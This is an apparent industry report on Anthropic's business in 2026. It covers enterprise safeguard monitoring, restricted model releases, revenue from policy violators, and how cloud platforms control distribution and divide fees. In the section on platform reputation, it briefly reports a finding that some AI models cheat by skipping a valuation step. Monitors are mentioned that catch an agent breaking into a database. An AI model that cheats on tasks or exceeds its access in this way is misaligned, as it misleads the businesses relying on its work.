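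In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its top models without retaining customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic followed on September 1 by announcing a replacement for its own rule, which had taken effect less than three months earlier. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company designed the replacement with more than 100 customers and gives eligible ones zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system is ready. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes Anthropic on what regulated customers wanted from any review of flagged material: "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own".

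Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, works in four steps:

1. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated monitors search them for patterns across many requests.
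3. If a monitor finds a likely threat, it creates a case file that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security staff investigate.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud platforms cannot read the conversations. On Bedrock and on the Google-run version of Claude, the platform operates the monitors. Customers pay for the storage, and those who buy through Microsoft Foundry must wait.

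This decision gives the clearest evidence here that a safety rule reduced sales. Anthropic has acknowledged that many customers found it difficult to use models with data retention, it changed the rule quickly, and a rival had just offered better terms. The size of the loss is unknown. Mowshowitz lists the retention terms among several causes of Anthropic's weak third quarter, and the original rule was in force for two of that quarter's three months. If the rule had reduced that quarter's revenue by 1%, the loss would have been about $170 million, slightly less than the value of the Pentagon contract.

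The evidence for a trust gain is weaker. An engineer at Cisco praised the new system for keeping data under customers' control without giving up safety, and called that balance critical to wider adoption. But he was endorsing a product at its launch, and much of his praise was for customers' control over their data. Anthropic also says that customers "generally understood" why retention was useful, but that doesn't show they would pay for it.

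However, the monitors may now be worth something to the buyer, because Anthropic has made a safeguard that mainly protected outsiders protect the customer too. They can detect that a thief is using the bank's login details, or that one of the bank's own agents has broken into an internal database. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases, so it could compare spending by customers who already have it with spending by similar customers who are still waiting. That comparison would be much stronger evidence of demand than an endorsement.

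### Models that most customers cannot buy

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as a model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software against attack, and expanded the group to 150 in June. A few weeks later it released the next version as two models. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went only to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Forrester lists the government among the recipients even though Trump had ordered it to stop using Anthropic's products four months earlier.

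Splitting the model made the restriction cost Anthropic much less, because it could sell most of the model's ability to everyone and hold back only the most dangerous part. When a request to Fable 5 touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can block it and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes to harmless requests.

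A safeguard with an average block rate of 5% can still seriously affect a few customers. If one customer in 25 did only security testing and had every session blocked, the average would still be only 4%. A bank drafting loan memos would hardly notice the safeguard, but a security firm refused access to Mythos might take its business elsewhere. OpenAI would not offer that firm an unrestricted equivalent, since it also limits its GPT-5.6 Cyber model to eligible customers. When leading developers adopt similar limits, each loses fewer sales but also gains less of an advantage from being careful.

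A developer that warns its model is dangerous can lose sales. In June, Anthropic blocked access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under US government orders, and its senior technical staff went to Washington to argue against an export control. Fable 5 later returned, and TechRadar reported that Anthropic called the shutdown "a misunderstanding". A bank that had built its loan system around Fable would have needed a replacement at short notice. The episode would make Anthropic a less predictable supplier for that bank, however well Claude behaved.

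Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's decisions make commercial sense, and that the company is unusual in how it justifies them. According to the article, those justifications give Anthropic its special appeal but also encourage cynics, who see talk of danger as a way to advertise how powerful the model is. The article considers this cynical reading and asks why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that is doing what Anthropic says it wants.

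That appeal is hard to separate from the model's ability. The Glasswing group tripled in size, but Anthropic chose who could join, and the partners wanted a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Their interest shows demand for the restricted model, but not that the restriction made them or anyone else trust Anthropic more.

### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers violating its policies or terms of service. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least eight times the value of the Pentagon contract. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a company sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model.

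Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who buy Claude through cloud platforms and resellers, and to people who use it inside other companies' software. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These totals are a poor measure of lost revenue, since banning a free account costs Anthropic nothing, while a single distiller might spend millions. Some of the 5% to 7% may also have come from customers Anthropic has since cut off.

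If Anthropic had turned away all these customers from the start, it would have lost their revenue but saved the cost of serving them. Its computing and infrastructure costs were 57 cents per dollar of revenue over the nine months. Those costs include training new models, which would have continued anyway, so if rule-breakers cost as much to serve as other customers, Anthropic would have saved at most 57 cents per dollar of lost revenue. The net loss would then have been at least $0.7 billion to $1.0 billion, increasing Anthropic's $1.3 billion operating loss for the period to roughly $2.0 billion to $2.3 billion.

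The true cost could be lower. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra, and with fewer rule-breakers it could have rented less or served other customers sooner. Some of the rule-breakers it warned might have changed their behaviour and stayed. A distiller is also a poor long-term customer because it pays once for answers that could help it sell a cheaper rival to Claude.

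Other factors could push the cost up. A detection system strict enough to catch most distillers will also flag some legitimate customers who send huge numbers of similar requests. The bank, with its 10,000 loan files a month, might look a little like a distiller. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, so one mistaken or disputed ban could be very expensive. Anthropic's new retention system may also slow enforcement, because the customer's own staff now investigate flagged activity, and a customer that is breaking the rules on purpose has no reason to report itself.

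Enforcement would have to raise Anthropic's other sales by 5.3% to 7.5% to recover the lost revenue through increased trust alone. That seems unlikely, because most customers would never notice the rule-breakers were gone. Enforcement against distillers is easier to justify as a way to protect Anthropic's own technology, and any profitable developer might do the same without claiming to care about safety.

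The estimate also complicates Anthropic's claim to be a safety-oriented developer, since a company sacrifices nothing for a rule while it still earns money from customers who break it. But Anthropic may not have been able to identify these customers in time, and it disclosed the figure to investors. OpenAI and Google may have just as many such customers.

### The promise of no advertising

Anthropic has used its pledge to keep Claude ad-free mainly to attract customers. It made the pledge and ran a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026, after OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and low-cost Go plan.

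Both companies' decisions make sense for their businesses. Many of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and advertising can help cover the cost of serving them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, so it gives up much less by refusing advertisers. This difference in cost meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, and Anthropic's promise to refuse ads does distinguish the two companies. But Anthropic's cost is low because it has fewer free users, not because its models are safer.

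The promise to keep advertisements out of Claude could still matter to a consumer. Someone who asks Claude which mortgage to choose can be confident that no lender has paid to appear beside the answer. A business gains much less, because OpenAI tested advertisements only on its free and cheapest consumer plans, so a bank choosing between Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra for its loan files would see no advertisements with either.

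Sacra describes the campaign as an example of Anthropic setting itself apart on trust, but this is a description of the company's marketing, not of the campaign's effect on sales. Any rise in sign-ups after the game would reflect both the appeal of the promise and Claude's exposure to an enormous television audience. To separate these effects, Anthropic could show one group an ad that makes the promise and a similar group an ad that doesn't, then compare how many people in each subscribe and stay.

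The promise is also narrower than it may sound. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let individual subscribers and free users choose whether the company could train its models on their conversations, and Anthropic keeps the data of those who agree for five years. The change did not apply to customers on commercial terms, including those who buy through Amazon and Google. Unlike the bank, a consumer who chose Claude because it had no advertisements could therefore still be supplying Anthropic with training data.

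## How cloud platforms control access to business customers

A business that trusts a developer's model still has to buy it, and most large businesses already buy computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. 龙 reports that sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) puts the cloud providers' share at 48% for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in that period was $33.2 billion, so about $15.9 billion came through the platforms and $17.3 billion through its own sales.

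A developer with enough staff and patience can bypass some of the ways platforms control access to these customers, but bypassing others would cost more than the sale is worth.

### Contracts and billing

If the bank buys Claude directly, its purchasing, legal and risk staff must approve a new supplier. If it buys Claude through Bedrock, the charge appears on its existing bill. If setting up a new supplier takes 150 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $9,000, nearly as much as the bank's first month of loan memos. That cost hardly matters for a contract worth millions, but it can easily stop a small trial, and large contracts often start as small trials.

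Developers also depend on cloud platforms to collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. According to 龙, Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay in these collections could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer.

To sell to business customers without going through a cloud platform, a developer needs its own salespeople, lawyers and credit controllers, and a separate agreement with every large customer. Anthropic earns about half its revenue this way, but a developer with 50 employees would struggle to do the same.

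### A $10 million commitment

Committed spend is harder to get round because it changes what the customer pays.

Suppose a firm has a year left on its AWS contract and has promised to spend another $10 million in that time. If it spends less, it must pay AWS the difference. It expects to need $8 million of ordinary cloud services and also wants $2 million of Claude, which has the same list price through AWS as it does directly from Anthropic.

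Suppose a firm has committed to spend $10 million with AWS but uses only $8 million of cloud services. If it buys $2 million of Claude directly from Anthropic, it pays $12 million in total, because it still owes AWS the $2 million shortfall. If it buys Claude through AWS, the purchase counts toward the commitment and the total is $10 million. The firm would have paid AWS that much without Claude, so Claude adds nothing to its spending. Anthropic could match this only by giving Claude away to customers who buy directly.

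The advantage depends on how much of the commitment the firm would otherwise waste:

| Ordinary cloud services needed | Total with Claude bought directly | Total with Claude bought through AWS | What Claude adds to the AWS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $12 million | $10 million | nothing |
| $9 million | $12 million | $11 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $12 million | $12 million | $2 million |

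In the last row, the firm would have used its whole commitment anyway, so buying through the platform saves it no money. Managers may still prefer to buy that way because the finance department has already approved the cloud budget, and a new supplier would need a new approval.

Claude is also free only until the contract ends. A firm that knew it would need $8 million of cloud services could have promised to spend only that much. When it renews, its use of Claude lets it promise more, perhaps for a bigger discount, and the larger commitment ties its model purchases to the platform for several more years.

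The platforms have different rules on which purchases count towards a customer's spending commitment, and large customers negotiate their own. Since May 2025, AWS has counted software bought through its marketplace only if the product runs on AWS, and its standard terms let such purchases cover up to 25% of a commitment. Claude on Bedrock appears to meet the first condition, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that its terms describe it as "Deployed on AWS". Google's standard marketplace terms also have a 25% limit. Microsoft counts eligible marketplace purchases in full, and when Claude arrived on Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would qualify. Purchases directly from Anthropic do not count towards commitments to any of the three platforms.

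A limit can raise what the firm pays for Claude. Suppose the firm originally committed $20 million, so marketplace purchases can cover up to $5 million, and it has already used $4 million of that on other companies' software. If the limit applies to models, only $1 million of its Claude purchase counts toward the commitment. The firm then pays $11 million in total, and Claude costs it $1 million instead of nothing. Because contracts are private, outsiders cannot tell how many customers face such a limit.

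Unspent commitments may help developers of expensive models. If a firm with enough unspent commitment to AWS could do the same work with a $500,000 open-weight model there, neither that model nor a more expensive one would add to its total spending, so it might as well choose the better one. The large companies in YipitData's panel moved to high-end models while cheaper ones were available, perhaps because they were willing to pay for reliability, or perhaps because they had committed money they would otherwise lose.

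A developer can respond to a customer's committed cloud spend in two ways. It can approach the customer before it signs its next cloud contract, so that the customer commits less to the platform and keeps budget for a direct purchase. This requires good timing and a customer willing to give up part of its discount. The developer can also sell through the platform and pay the distribution fee.

### Security and government approvals

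A bank that already uses AWS has probably spent months reviewing its security, including its encryption, audit reports and data-centre access rules. Much of that review also applies to Claude when AWS runs it on Bedrock. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, does this more formally for government buyers. It assesses a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Amazon and Google brought Claude within their own high-level FedRAMP approvals in 2025, which spared Anthropic much of the work of qualifying alone.

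A developer can obtain its own certificates and approvals, as Anthropic has done with ISO/IEC 42001, but it has to repeat the work for other standards and countries, and each customer may still want its own review. A developer that runs its model inside a cloud platform still faces this problem if it controls the service itself. Anthropic, for example, gives up some of AWS's approvals by controlling Claude Platform on AWS.

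A cloud platform's approvals also cannot overcome a customer's objection to the model's developer. President Trump was objecting to Anthropic itself when he told federal agencies to stop using its technology, so Amazon's security record could not help.

### Customer data

Platforms charge customers for sending data out, but the charge is tiny for most uses of a language model. The bank's 10,000 loan files a month come to about 5 gigabytes at 500 kilobytes each. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a typical top rate at AWS, sending them to Anthropic would cost 45 cents a month. Moving a 500-terabyte archive would cost about $25,000 to $45,000 at rates of 5 to 9 cents, a small expense for a large bank.

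For a bank that keeps its data on AWS, the main expense of using a model hosted elsewhere is rebuilding the systems around that data. The bank has already set rules on which loan officers can open which files, kept logs for its auditors and built a search index. A model on AWS can use all of these, while one hosted elsewhere needs new connections and permissions, which the bank's staff must test. If the bank's own policy forbids customer files from leaving AWS, an outside supplier gains nothing by charging less per token.

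Developers can avoid moving a customer's whole archive by building connectors, which fetch a file when the model needs it, but the text of each fetched file still leaves the platform. To prevent that, the developer has to run its model inside the platform, which requires the platform's cooperation.

Anthropic's own safety rules may have strengthened the platforms. After a year under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards monitoring system, the bank's own AWS account would hold a large record of its dealings with Claude. This is probably better for the bank's privacy than storage at Anthropic, but the bank would have one more thing to rebuild if it left AWS.

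### Listings, promotion and defaults

A platform decides which models appear in its catalogue, which ones its salespeople recommend, and which ones its software selects first. Refusing to list a model is the most direct of these powers, but refusing a leading model would also hurt the platform. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think these services differ mainly in access to the most capable models, and less in price, speed or catalogue size. They estimated in May 2026 that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. If Amazon had removed Claude then, customers would have lost much of their reason to use Bedrock.

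A cloud platform can also use promotion as a subtler way to steer customers toward its own model. Salespeople who earn a larger bonus for selling that model have a reason to show it to customers first. The platform can also offer free credits for the model or make it the default in a tool for building agents, and many customers never change a default. The platform can do all this without breaking a contract, and a competing developer would find it hard to prove that it lost sales as a result.

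Developers can best reduce their dependence on a cloud platform by offering a model that customers ask for by name, as they do with Claude, GPT and Gemini. This is harder when a model's main advantage is a lower rate of rare errors, since few customers can see that advantage for themselves. A safety-oriented developer may therefore depend more on the platform's recommendation when its model is safer than its rivals but no more capable.

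### Scarce computing power

Every answer from a model uses computing power, so a platform short of it must decide whose customers to serve. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that most of Microsoft's AI computing power goes to OpenAI under long contracts. Google needs its chips to develop and run Gemini, to serve other cloud customers and to sell to companies such as Anthropic. Ontiveros and colleagues also estimate that Google was adding much less capacity for its model-selling service than Amazon was adding for Bedrock. These analysts' estimates suggest that Google's other plans could limit Claude's sales through its platform, no matter how many customers wanted it.

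Anthropic has tried to get around this by renting computing capacity from several providers. GeekWire's *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending* (2026) reports that more of its computing deals are for Google's chips or with SpaceX than with Amazon or Microsoft. Capacity at short notice is expensive, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links Anthropic's spending on it to its swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third.

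New suppliers can bring the same conflict. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents computers to Anthropic, also develops the rival Grok models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that either company can cancel these deals on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. This gives Anthropic flexibility but also lets a competitor withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity within three months.

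Anthropic can't use computers from outside Amazon to serve every customer. If a bank's compliance staff insist on Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic can serve the bank only with machines that Amazon makes available there.

### Amazon's and Google's four roles

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes the two companies' expected shareholdings from the prospectus. The minimum computing purchases below come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

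| Role | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | 14.7% expected after the share offering | 13.7% expected after the share offering |
| Computing supplier | At least $110.0 billion of purchases promised | At least $121.3 billion of purchases promised |
| Seller of Claude | Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Google Cloud |
| Competitor | Nova models | Gemini models |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic give them little formal control. Their Class N shares generally carry no votes, and Anthropic describes the holders of that class as mainly "strategic business partners". Contracts also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. Each can waive its own limit, and Amazon's expected stake is above 12%. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's prospectus defines main shareholders and related parties by their votes, so the company's largest business relationships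 fall outside the sections where an investor would normally look for conflicts of interest.

The platforms' funding gives them more influence over Anthropic than their votes do. Zinner describes up to $15 billion in further funding from Amazon, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing milestones under the companies' commercial agreements. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts, and can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has usually beaten such targets. But if its sales fell, perhaps because customers had moved to Google's Gemini, it could lose access to some of Google's money just when it needed it.

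Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that did not convert into shares because of the 12% limit. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by keeping payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, instead of waiting for Anthropic to pay as an ordinary lender would.

龙 reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on a few partners creates "complex" relationships that could produce conflicts of interest and limit its access to computing power. Anthropic added that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. For example, if Amazon knows that a bank pays 15% below list price for Claude, it can offer its own model at 20% below.

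Amazon's investment in Anthropic only slightly reduces its incentive to steer customers to its own models. Suppose a sale of Claude would leave Anthropic with $30 of profit, and Amazon could earn the same $30 by selling the customer its own model, Nova. Amazon would gain $30 directly and lose about $4.40 through its 14.7% stake, for a net gain of about $25.60. Many customers want Claude itself, which probably protects Anthropic more than the investment does. If Amazon pushed Nova on a customer who asked for Claude, the customer might buy Claude from Google instead, and Amazon would also lose the hosting revenue and the fee.

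Companies list many risks in a prospectus that never happen, and Anthropic's warning is not evidence that Amazon or Google has misused its information. Anthropic also told investors that the same relationships are a competitive advantage. But it depends on the platforms more than they depend on it. Almost half its revenue passes through them, while Cape Fear Advisors calculates that its promised purchases equal about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue and 4% of that of Google's parent, Alphabet.

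### How exclusive sales ended

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so a business that wanted GPT models from a large cloud platform initially had to use Azure. A bank that kept its files on AWS had to either send data to Azure or buy directly from OpenAI.

Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI loosened in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft let OpenAI rent new computing power elsewhere, as long as Microsoft had the right of first refusal. That August, Amazon began offering OpenAI's open-weight models, which it could do because anyone may run them. In October, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, but OpenAI's main API products stayed exclusive to Azure. A few days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon. Amazon could not sell OpenAI's top models until Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again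 in 2026.

Microsoft was meanwhile widening its own range of models. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Microsoft began selling Claude and committed $5 billion to Anthropic, while Nvidia committed $10 billion. Anthropic agreed at the same time to buy computing power from Azure, and has now promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. According to Zinner, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products.

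| Platform | Leading closed models sold in early 2025 | Leading closed models sold in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Claude | Claude and GPT |
| Microsoft | GPT | GPT and Claude |
| Google | Gemini and Claude | Gemini and Claude |

OpenAI and Microsoft both had reasons to change their arrangement. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying and could not easily reach AWS's customers. Microsoft risked losing customers who wanted Claude and was uncomfortable depending so heavily on one developer. Google has kept Gemini off AWS and Microsoft's cloud. It can do so because it owns both a leading model and a cloud, and Gemini gives customers a reason to choose Google's cloud.

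The end of exclusivity leaves developers with less to lose if a deal with one platform fails. If Amazon demanded worse terms, Anthropic could still sell to many businesses through Microsoft and Google. But the firm with $10 million to spend at AWS would not move to Azure just because Claude was there too. The economist Mark Armstrong called this kind of market, where sellers use every platform but each buyer mostly uses one, a "competitive bottleneck". Sellers have to deal with every platform to reach all the buyers, so each platform keeps power over access to its own buyers. Businesses that spread their work over several clouds weaken the bottleneck.

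Amazon also has a better alternative now if it loses Claude. When Claude was the only leading closed model on Bedrock, losing it would have severely harmed the service. Amazon can now offer GPT-6.2 Astra to the same customers on the same bill. The change that freed OpenAI from Microsoft may therefore have weakened Anthropic's bargaining position with Amazon, and it has certainly made it easier for Bedrock customers to switch from Claude while staying on AWS.

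### What developers get in return

Cloud platforms do useful work for their fee. Anthropic told investors that the platforms' sales networks let it reach existing cloud customers on a scale it believes no single organisation could easily copy. The claim is plausible, although Anthropic had a reason to reassure investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's workforce at about 5,300 people, many of whom presumably do research or engineering. A company of that size cannot send a salesperson to every hospital, insurer and city council that already has an AWS account. Amazon also handles support requests and much of the compliance paperwork for Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

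The platforms' rising share of revenue doesn't show how much of this business is new. Some customers would have bought directly from Anthropic if Claude had not been on their cloud, so Anthropic pays a fee on sales it could have made alone. Others would never have finished the paperwork to buy directly. A developer could estimate the proportions by counting how many existing direct customers moved their spending to a new platform after its models launched there, as Claude did at Microsoft.

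Platforms also take on risk. A developer that leases computers for $60 million a year for five years owes $300 million even if demand halves in the second year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain that selling through a platform gives a developer capacity without a long lease, though at a higher cost. The platform has no guaranteed revenue from those machines, so it takes more risk than it would under a lease and expects a better margin.

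This benefit is probably greater for a small developer such as Mistral than for Anthropic, whose long contracts leave it with much of the risk that platform sales are supposed to remove. Anthropic must pay minimum amounts to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and Zinner reports that it can end those agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

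### Whose reputation the buyer relies on

A cloud platform's reputation can partly substitute for the model developer's. A bank using Amazon Bedrock relies on Amazon for security and most data handling, even if the model it uses there is Alibaba's Qwen. A developer's own reputation for careful data handling therefore gives it little advantage over less trusted rivals on the same platform.

Selling through a cloud platform probably helps unknown developers most. A bank might refuse to send loan files to an unfamiliar start-up but be willing to test the start-up's model right away on Amazon Bedrock. Claude loses some of its advantage over such models, though it also gains customers who trust Amazon more than Anthropic.

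Hosting a model on a cloud platform doesn't make it more honest. Gray Swan found large differences in cheating even among Google's own models, and Google also sells Claude. A bank therefore can't use its trust in Google's cloud to judge which of these models will skip a valuation.

On a platform, a safety-oriented developer's reputation should therefore matter mainly as a sign that its models behave predictably, which is what buyers find hardest to check. Some buyers may see the cloud provider's name on the invoice and assume that someone has checked this for them. A buyer who believes every model on Bedrock is safe enough has no reason to pay extra for the safest one.

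## How revenue is divided between model developer and cloud platform

When the bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue. Amazon keeps a distribution fee and also charges Anthropic for the computers that run the model. Anthropic describes similar arrangements with all three large clouds, in which it contracts directly with customers "while paying a fee to each CSP", or cloud service provider (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

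The fee also reduces what the developer earns from any safety premium. If the bank pays $10 more for Claude because it trusts the model, a platform charging a 16% fee keeps $1.60 of that $10.

### How large the distribution fee is

Cloud platforms' share of Anthropic's revenue rose quickly until 2025 and has barely changed since. The revenue figures below come from Rijo, and the cloud share for early 2026 comes from EconoTimes.

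| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds | Fees to channel partners | Fee per dollar of cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | unknown | unknown |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | about $10 million | about 8 cents |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | about $351 million | 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $2.7 to $2.8 billion | about 35 cents |

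龙 reports that Reuters calculated the 2025 fee from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The fees for 2024 and 2026 are rougher estimates, based on changes in Anthropic's spending. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, reports that fees to channel partners, the firms that help Anthropic sell Claude, rose by $341 million in 2025, which implies fees of about $10 million in 2024. The fees grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $120 million on all its sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, so the fees for the first half of 2026 cannot be much above $2.8 billion.

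The 35-cent rate assumes that nearly all of this money went to cloud platforms. Some may have gone to consulting firms that help businesses install Claude. But even if those firms received a tenth of the money, the platforms' rate would be about 31 cents, almost double the 2025 rate. For comparison, the large clouds' ordinary software marketplaces generally charge sellers around 3%.

The fee does not appear to include hosting. Anthropic's filing lists channel partners' fees under sales, marketing and partnerships, but lists "infrastructure costs associated with serving customer workloads through partner channels" under computing. A developer that budgeted only for the 16 cents would leave out hosting, which is often the larger payment.

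Haranas also writes that the sales and marketing total excludes spending on cloud providers such as Amazon, which seems to contradict Reuters. The excluded spending is most likely what Anthropic pays them for computing. The fees are also too large to have gone mainly to consultants, since Anthropic's main programme for such partners started with a budget of $100 million for 2026.

### Why the fee may have doubled

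Anthropic's cost of running its models fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that its gross margin on this work, which is the revenue left after computing costs, rose from 38% in 2025 to the mid-60s by May 2026. If those margins apply to Bedrock and don't already include the distribution fee, a $100 sale divides roughly as follows:

| Part of a $100 sale | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
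|---|---|---|
| Distribution fee | $16 | $35 |
| Computing to run the model | $62 | $35 |
| Left for Anthropic before training, staff and other costs | $22 | $30 |

Anthropic therefore kept more of each sale even though the fee rate doubled. On Bedrock, Amazon receives both the fee and the payment for computing, so its total receipts would have fallen from $78 to $70. A platform can also cut the distribution fee by $5 and charge $5 more for the same computers, which would leave the developer no better off.

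In this estimate, the platform's fee was 42% of the revenue left after computing costs in 2025 and 54% in early 2026. A profit-sharing contract with the platform would raise the fee as computing costs fall. Anthropic told investors that its sales and partnership costs may vary with changes in its distribution deals and "the cost to deliver our intelligence service", which is consistent with such a contract.

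But a simple profit share doesn't fit 2024, when Anthropic paid some fees even though Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put its gross margin at −94%, meaning it spent almost $2 on computing for each dollar of sales. If the platforms had taken 42% of the profit in both later periods, the fee would have reached only about 27 cents in 2026. Payments to other partners or new terms would have to explain the rest.

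The contracts that could show how revenue is divided are not public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include financing agreements, a chip lease and two office leases, but no marketplace contract with a cloud platform. Anthropic also blacked out many prices and targets in the commercial agreements it filed.

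### What Amazon earns from Bedrock

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Anthropic's Bedrock deal has three parts: a flat fee for computing, a share of revenue, and performance thresholds that depend on how many tokens Anthropic sells or how much customers spend. They estimate that Claude was bringing in about $26 million per megawatt of Bedrock's computing power in early 2026, and that Amazon's operating margin on Bedrock was about 55%. These figures come from a financial model their firm sells to investors and are less certain than the fees in Anthropic's filing.

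An invented example shows how a deal of this kind could produce such a high margin. Suppose Amazon charges Anthropic $9 million a year for a megawatt of computing that costs Amazon $8 million to provide. If it only rented out the computers, its margin would be 11%. Suppose it also takes 35% of sales:

| Claude sales per megawatt | Amazon receives | Amazon's profit | Amazon's margin | Left for Anthropic |
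|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $13.6 million | $5.6 million | 41% | loss of $0.6 million |
| $26 million | $18.1 million | $10.1 million | 56% | $7.9 million |

Doubling sales on the same machines nearly doubles Amazon's profit and turns Anthropic's small loss into a large gain. Both companies therefore benefit from software that gets more tokens out of each machine. But if sales are weak, the flat fee means Anthropic takes the loss while Amazon still makes a profit.

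Amazon can also increase its profit by lowering its computing costs. It said in November 2025 that its own Trainium chips handled more than half of the tokens on Bedrock. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock supplied only 4% of AWS's revenue in early 2026 but 30% of the growth in AWS's gross profit over the previous year. If that is right, Amazon has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic and a strong reason to defend its share.

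### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft on a different basis: according to press reports, 20% of its revenue, including ChatGPT subscriptions and direct sales to businesses. If the bank bought $100 of GPT from OpenAI, Microsoft would receive $20 without having found the customer or sent the bill. These payments look more like a return on Microsoft's early support for OpenAI than a distribution fee.

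In October 2025, the companies changed the terms so that the payments would continue until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people at most valuable work. They changed the terms again in April 2026, and OpenAI now pays the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress.

The cap affects how much each sale ultimately costs OpenAI. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, another $100 sale makes it pay $20 sooner but does not increase the total it pays. Otherwise, the sale adds the full $20 to that total.

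The April revision also ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI of a share, reportedly about 20%, of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI now has more reason to prefer customers who buy directly or through Amazon.

When OpenAI sells through Amazon, however, it may have to pay both Amazon and Microsoft for the same sale. If Amazon charged 16% and Microsoft's 20% applied to the full price, OpenAI would keep $64 of every $100 before paying for computing. Amazon's actual fee for OpenAI's models is not public, so this calculation is only an illustration.

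### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and treats the platform's fee as a cost. Accountants call this gross reporting. Under net reporting, Anthropic would record only what was left after the fee. With a 16% fee and $70 of other costs, a $100 sale would look like this:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Distribution fee shown as a cost | $16 | none |
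| Other costs | $70 | $70 |
| Profit | $14 | $14 |
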